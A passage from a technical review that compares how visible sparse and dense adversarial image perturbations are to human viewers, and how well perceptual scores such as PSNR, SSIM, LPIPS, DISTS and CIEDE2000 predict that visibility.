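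Liu and colleagues' own attack scored lowest in every class. It accounts for brightness, texture and colour, and sometimes makes very large changes where it predicts people will miss them. In one image it changed a single channel of one pixel by 210 levels, which scored 0.34 for visibility under the paper's formula. A change of 125 levels to one channel in another image scored 0.65. These scores are predictions, but they show that a model of vision can rank two one-pixel changes in the opposite order to average distortion.

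Location and colouring can also matter for changes confined to a patch. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared altered images with the originals. They picked out 94.5% of the images altered by a patch attack called MPGD, but only 4.2% of those altered by IAP. IAP chooses the patch's position and adjusts its contents to make it hard to see. Because it does both, the study can't show how much each contributes.

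### When viewers don't have the original

A person checking images usually has no original for comparison. Most recent studies of this situation use dense attacks, for which limiting the change to each value also limits average distortion. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) measured how often people notice that an image has been altered. People almost always missed the smallest changes and detected larger ones with some consistency.

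Changes to an image can be hard to detect even with the original beside it. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared pairs of face photographs, one altered by at most 4 levels per value. They could choose either photograph or say the two were the same. They were right 35% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Participants in Sen and colleagues' study noticed FGSM's pattern on the panda at an average of about 4 levels, but they could step back and forth between versions, which probably makes small changes easier to see.

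Attacks with the same limit on how much they change pixel values can differ greatly in visibility. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compares four attacks that each change values by up to 16 levels. Ten participants saw 40 altered images and had to choose the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to choose half the images, these percentages show which attacks are more visible, but not how often people would notice them in normal use.

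In another test, which included unaltered images, participants identified 42% of the images altered by the paper's own attack at a limit of 16 levels and 27.4% at a limit of 8. Lowering the limit made this attack harder to detect, as one would expect if Su and colleagues' claim is correct.

Studies that don't show people the original for comparison need to include unaltered images as a control, because people sometimes think those are modified too. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight people judged single images to be original or modified. They called 8.5% of the unaltered images modified, compared with 43% of the images from the least visible attack and 88.5% from the most visible. The paper treats these results as only a rough indication because it had so few participants.

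*SCOOTER* (2025) proposes a more detailed method, in which participants rate 106 images, some real and some altered, on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". Attention checks identify people who answer carelessly. Unlike a yes-or-no question, the scale can separate images that look slightly odd from those that people are sure have been altered.

### Why the thresholds don't carry over to small images

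The thresholds that Sen and colleagues measured on photographs 299 pixels wide do not apply directly to 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 images, because visibility depends on how large a changed pixel appears. On a screen with pixels 0.25 millimetres wide, an unenlarged CIFAR-10 image is 8 millimetres across, so researchers often enlarge such images. Sharif and colleagues showed theirs at the original size and at two and four times that width.

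Enlarging an image makes a single changed pixel much easier to see. Under Ricco's law, the smallest change in brightness that people can notice in a spot is roughly inversely proportional to the spot's area. The law holds only for spots small enough that the eye adds up all the light from them. Within that limit, doubling an image's width and height quadruples each pixel's area, so people might notice a brightness change a quarter as large. Moving further from the screen makes the pixel harder to see because it appears smaller.

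If a CIFAR-10 image is enlarged to 299 pixels across, each original pixel covers about 87 screen pixels, close to the size of the 96-pixel box on the cat, which people noticed when it changed by 35 levels. By this rough comparison, a one-pixel change averaging 123 levels would be far above the threshold, which fits the high visibility scores that Liu and colleagues' participants gave the one-pixel attack. On the original 299-by-299 photographs, where a single pixel is tiny, many people missed a change of 128 levels in one channel.

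The same comparison can't show whether people would notice a five-pixel change averaging 20 levels. The average is below 35, but five pixels change instead of one, and some may change by much more than 20 levels. Enlarging a small photograph also makes it blurred or blocky, which could hide a changed pixel or make it stand out.

Sen and colleagues' participants used their own computers and tablets, so screen brightness and viewing distance varied between people. This affects the thresholds more than the differences between them, because each participant judged every kind of change, presumably on the same screen. The finding that people noticed changes around the cat's eyes sooner is therefore more likely to hold elsewhere than the exact figures of 37 and 62 levels.

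A direct test of Su and colleagues' claim would use the altered images from the five-pixel attack. Researchers could scale each perturbation up or down without moving its pixels, and record how often people notice it at each average distortion. They would need to keep the enlargement and viewing distance constant, and include unaltered images as a control. Showing the originals to one group but not to another would show how much detection depends on being able to compare the two.

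## Choosing a perceptual score to report beside the average

Tests with viewers take time and money, so most papers instead report a perceptual score, which is computed from the original and altered images and should track how different they look. Common choices are PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, DISTS and CIEDE2000. In their usual form, these scores average over the whole image in some way, so a change to a few pixels can score very well even if viewers can easily see it.

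### PSNR

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on the mean squared error (MSE), which is the sum of the squared changes divided by the number of channel values in the image:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE).

The unit is the decibel (dB), and a higher value means that the images are more alike. For the three perturbations of a 32 by 32 image compared earlier, again assuming equal changes, the results are:

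| | One pixel at 123 levels | Five pixels at 20.44 | All 1,024 pixels at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared changes | 45,387 | 6,267 | 196,608 |
| MSE over the whole image | 14.8 | 2.04 | 64 |
| PSNR over the whole image | 36.4 dB | 45.0 dB | 30.1 dB |
| PSNR over modified pixels only | 6.3 dB | 21.9 dB | 30.1 dB |

Both sparse changes have a higher PSNR than the dense one over the whole image, but a lower PSNR over the modified pixels alone. Including the unchanged pixels raises the PSNR of the one-pixel change by 30.1 dB. The increase is greater in a larger image, so the same pixel change has a PSNR of 53.3 dB in a 224 by 224 photograph.

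Sen and colleagues asked people to stop at the first visible difference, and their results show how misleading a PSNR cutoff can be. On the panda photograph, people noticed a change to 96 scattered pixels at 31 levels (48.0 dB) and a change to the whole image at 9.5 levels (28.6 dB). A cutoff that treated everything above 40 dB as invisible would pass scattered changes that people can see and reject a whole-image change of 5 levels, which most people would miss.

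PSNR squares each change, so unlike average distortion, it depends on how evenly the change is spread. The even and uneven five-pixel perturbations from the section on concentration both average 20.44 levels, but their PSNRs are 45.0 and 38.7 dB.

For images of the same size, PSNR ranks perturbations in the same order as L2, so reporting both adds nothing. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of attacks on medical image classifiers, found a rank correlation of −1.0 between PSNR and L2 across 1,260 test configurations. The correlation between PSNR and SSIM was 0.97, so even SSIM added little in that study.

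### SSIM

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two images one small window at a time. In each window, it multiplies three factors that compare average brightness, contrast (the standard deviation of the pixel values) and structure (the correlation between the two versions). Identical windows score 1, and the final score is the average over all windows.

SSIM takes contrast into account, so a changed pixel lowers the score less in a textured area than in a flat one. The table gives the score of a single 7 by 7 window in a greyscale image, computed with the standard constants. The window has an average brightness of 128, and the changed pixel starts at that average.

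| Change to one pixel | Smooth window | Textured window (standard deviation of 40 levels) |
|---|---|---|
| 123 levels | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| 20.44 levels | 0.87 | 1.00 |

This matches the finding from vision science that texture hides small changes. But averaging over windows hides most of the effect. A 32 by 32 image has 676 such windows, and a pixel away from the edges appears in 49 of them. If the whole image is smooth, the 123-level change lowers the final score only to 0.94, or to 0.999 in a 224 by 224 image. A researcher could also report the lowest window score, which is 0.16 in both cases.

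### LPIPS and DISTS

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares how a neural network responds to the two images. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compute it as follows:

1. Run both images through an image classifier and record the outputs of several layers. At each position in a layer, these outputs form a list of numbers, one per feature.
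2. Scale every list to length 1.
3. At each position, take the squared Euclidean distance between the two images' lists, and average over the positions in the layer.
4. Add up the averages for all layers and take the square root.

A score of 0 means that the network responds identically to both images. The original LPIPS also weights the features to fit human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the weights.

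Step 3 also dilutes sparse changes. Suppose a change affects 1% of the positions in each of five layers, with a distance of 1 at each affected position. Every layer contributes 0.01, so the score is √0.05, or 0.22. If the image had 49 times as many positions and the change affected the same number of them, the score would be 0.03.

DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) also uses network features, but it compares each feature across the whole image. It measures whether the feature has the same average strength in both images, which describes texture, and whether it varies in the same way from place to place, which describes structure. Replacing one patch of grass with another therefore has little effect on the score. A few altered pixels also barely change a whole-image average, so a low DISTS is weak evidence that the alterations are hard to see.

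### CIEDE2000

CIEDE2000 is a formula for the difference between two colours. It expresses each colour as a lightness, a position between green and red, and a position between blue and yellow, then weights the differences to match human colour vision. For large patches side by side, the smallest difference people can see is about 1.

The formula gives one value per pixel, so a paper must also state how it combines them. Suppose one perturbation changes a single pixel by 40 units and another changes five pixels by 8 units each. In a 32 by 32 image, the average over all pixels is 0.04 for both, but the average over modified pixels is 40 for the first and 8 for the second. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (2025) instead takes the L2 norm of the per-pixel values, which would give 40 and 17.9.

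Colour scores can disagree with PSNR and SSIM. *Anti-I2V* (2026) alters photographs in a colour space of this kind to stop others from turning them into videos. Of the six methods it compares, its own has the lowest SSIM (0.80) and the second-lowest PSNR (32.2 dB), but the third-best LPIPS (0.200). *Anti-I2V* argues that people notice its colour changes less than the pixel differences suggest.

### How the scores respond to simple patterns

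Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, tested 34 scores on patterns that vision scientists use to measure eyesight. They added a small striped patch to a plain background, larger stripes or random noise, and checked whether each score rose in line with the patch's visibility to people. A result of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

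| Score | Plain background | Stripes | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (brightness only) | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| SSIM | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| DISTS | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| CIEDE2000 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| sCIELab | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

LPIPS was among the best at predicting when a busy background hides a change, but did much worse on plain backgrounds. PSNR and CIEDE2000 treat each pixel separately, so they can't distinguish fine stripes from broad ones, although people see some widths far better than others. SSIM did badly on plain backgrounds because it gives too much weight to very fine detail. sCIELab, a colour-difference measure that allows for the eye's weaker response to fine detail, did better than CIEDE2000 on plain backgrounds. ColorVideoVDP led on plain backgrounds, which is unsurprising because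 it is built on the same model of human sensitivity that supplied the correct answers for that test.

These results suggest that LPIPS may inaccurately score a changed pixel in a clear sky. They don't directly rank the scores for sparse attacks, because they involve striped patches rather than isolated pixels.

### Three studies with human viewers

In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) compared fifteen image-fidelity measures and three norms with human ratings. They made 360 altered images by applying six attacks at five strengths to twelve ImageNet photographs. Eighteen people saw each altered image beside its original and rated the damage from "very annoying" to "imperceptible".

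MAD (most apparent distortion), which treats faint and obvious distortions differently, matched the viewers' ranking best. Its rank correlation with their ratings was 0.973, compared with 0.958 for PSNR, 0.939 for SSIM and only 0.645 for L-infinity. Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable and that fidelity measures are a solid alternative. But the L2 norm did better than SSIM on this test. It also reached 0.958, because the images were all the same size and L2 therefore ranked them exactly as PSNR did.

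Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS on seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, including attacks that recolour an image or shift parts of it. Participants saw an original and an altered image for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether they were the same. Participants gave about 14,000 answers in total. When the two images were identical, they called them different 4.1% of the time.

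For each attack and strength, the researchers compared the average LPIPS with the share of pairs that people called different. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used the AlexNet network. Even an untrained network gave a better correlation than L2.

Sen and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion. They looked for a measure that has the same value for every change that people only just notice. SSIM and distances between the features in a network's last hidden layer both failed this test. The 3-norm, the best of the norms, came closer to passing than either.

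Their published thresholds also allow a comparison with average distortion. For each measure, the table gives the largest value divided by the smallest across the eight just-noticeable changes to the cat and the panda listed in the previous section. This ratio would be 1 for a perfect measure.

| Measure | Cat | Panda |
|---|---|---|
| L2 (same ranking as PSNR) | 3.5 | 9.4 |
| Average distortion | 2.9 | 5.2 |
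| 3-norm | 1.8 | 3.3 |

The 3-norm is more consistent than average distortion on both photographs, and L2 is less consistent. The 3-norm is 177, 50 and 116 levels for the one-pixel, five-pixel and dense perturbations in the PSNR table, so the one-pixel change ranks as the largest. However, Sen and colleagues picked the value 3 because it fitted these same three photographs, and another value might fit other images better.

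### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the range of images each study used. The first two studies mixed invisible changes with obvious ones. Strengthening an attack makes its changes easier to see and also worsens nearly every score, so even a crude score will correlate well with the ratings. Sen and colleagues compared changes that were all equally visible, so a score could do well only by treating different kinds of change consistently, which is also necessary for comparing a sparse attack with a dense one.

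The three studies also differed in their perturbations. Only Sen and colleagues included changes to a few pixels. Fezza and colleagues used attacks that can alter the whole image, and Laidlaw and colleagues excluded visible patches from the changes that LPIPS is meant to cover.

Sen and colleagues did not test LPIPS, so their poor result for network features is not direct evidence against it. They used the last layer of Inception V3, the network their two attacks were designed to fool. On the macaw, the just-noticeable version of the PGD attack had a feature distance of 13.6, compared with 1.8 for 288 scattered red values. An attack is meant to change what the network computes, so a large distance in that network is unsurprising and shows little about human vision. Laidlaw and colleagues got their best result with several layers of AlexNet, a different network from the classifiers under attack.

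For SSIM, the type of change probably matters most. In a window with an average of 60 levels and a standard deviation of 10, raising every value by 9.5 levels gives an SSIM of 0.99, because the pattern stays the same. Random changes of 4 levels up or down give 0.94. On the panda, people first noticed a whole-image shift and the FGSM attack's pattern at roughly these sizes, but SSIM scores the random pattern as much worse.

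The 0.94 for LPIPS also looks stronger than it is because it describes 21 group averages. Predictions for single images are usually less accurate.

### Recent tests on adversarial images

*SCOOTER* compared fifteen scores with human ratings image by image, for six attacks that recolour or redraw photographs. No score worked well for all six. The highest rank correlation was 0.46, for TOPIQ on the simplest recolouring attack, but TOPIQ's correlation on another attack was −0.06. For each of the other five attacks, the highest correlation was between 0.10 and 0.27. MAD, which did best in Fezza and colleagues' study, was not the best for any attack.

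These correlations are lower partly because *SCOOTER* analysed each attack separately, so differences in strength between attacks could not raise them. Participants also judged the images without seeing the originals, while all fifteen scores compare each image with its original. A recoloured wall, for example, may look natural even if it differs greatly from the original.

There is less evidence on sparse attacks. Wang and colleagues found that images from their attack, GreedyPixel, had higher SSIM and lower LPIPS than those from rival attacks, including BruSLeAttack, which changed fewer pixels. Viewers in their study found BruSLeAttack's changes easier to see, so the two scores matched the viewers' ranking of these attacks while the pixel count did not, but this is only one comparison.

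Some papers use an AI model to judge the images. In *XSPA*, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the original images a naturalness rating of 3.65 on a four-point scale and the altered images 2.71 to 2.89, even though the attack changes only about 1% of the pixels. In *SCOOTER*, GPT-4o consistently flagged the altered images from four of the six attacks. It can therefore catch some visible changes cheaply, but when it doesn't flag an image, that doesn't show that people would miss the changes.

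### What lower scores mean in the cap study

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* reports LPIPS and DISTS for its attacks on the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50, with and without a cap on the change to any one channel value. The medians over successful attacks were:

| Attack | Cap (levels) | LPIPS without cap | LPIPS with cap | Fall in LPIPS | Fall in DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
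| APGD-L1 | 4 | 0.0155 | 0.0049 | 68% | 62% |
| SLIDE | 8 | 0.0098 | 0.0073 | 26% | 18% |
| FMN-L1 | 8 | 0.0041 | 0.0025 | 38% | 33% |

Both scores also fell on the subset of images where the capped and uncapped attacks both succeeded, so losing the harder images doesn't explain the fall. The choice of attack mattered as much as the cap. FMN-L1 without a cap had a lower LPIPS than APGD-L1 with one.

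The researchers caution that lower scores do not show that people can't see the changes. The uncapped results support this caution, because APGD-L1 had a low median LPIPS of 0.0155 despite a median peak change of about 120 levels. Dense attacks that change each value by at most 8 levels often score much worse. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS of 0.067 at that limit, and *RAID* (2025) reports 0.09. The papers use different images, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that LPIPS can also make a concentrated change look small.

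The percentages are hard to interpret without a familiar reference. *Vision-Language Model Confidence* provides two. Saving an image as a high-quality JPEG gave an LPIPS of 0.006, and cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074. The paper's attack has an LPIPS between these two values, and the paper reports that a minority of the attack's changes are visible on close inspection. Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, also reports SSIM, LPIPS and PSNR but notes that a claim about human perception would need a separate test.

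### Which score to use

No single score suits every comparison of sparse attacks:

| Purpose | What to report beside average distortion |
|---|---|
| Compare settings of one attack with a fixed number of pixels | PSNR over the modified pixels, or L2, but not both |
| Compare a sparse attack with a dense one | The 3-norm and the peak change, both in levels |
| Check whether an attack hides its changes in texture | LPIPS, and the lowest SSIM of any window |
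| Compare attacks that mainly change colour | The mean and largest CIEDE2000 over modified pixels |
| Compare with published results | The same score and version that those papers used |
| Claim that people can't see the change | A test with viewers |

DISTS is more useful for changes to texture across a whole image than for changes to a few pixels. For LPIPS, a paper should name the network and say whether the images were enlarged first, since both affect the score. It should also give the score of a harmless change to the same images, such as JPEG compression, for comparison.

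An attack that minimises a score during its search will do well on that score, whether or not its changes are hard to see. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* notes that quality scores can disagree on adversarial images and that attackers can optimise against them, so it reports nine. Nine scores are of little use if several measure nearly the same thing, as PSNR and SSIM often do. A single score that the attack did not use in its search is better evidence of how visible the changes are.

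A viewer test is also the only way to settle a comparison when the scores disagree or the attacks change different parts of the image, because none of these scores accounts for where people look. Failing to find a difference is not enough to support a claim that a change is invisible, since a very small study would nearly always fail to find one. *SCOOTER* requires evidence that the average ratings of real and altered images lie within 0.2 points of each other, on a scale from −2 to 2. None of its six attacks met this standard. Images from the closest attack averaged −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real images in the same experiment. Each study needs about 50 participants and costs about £215.
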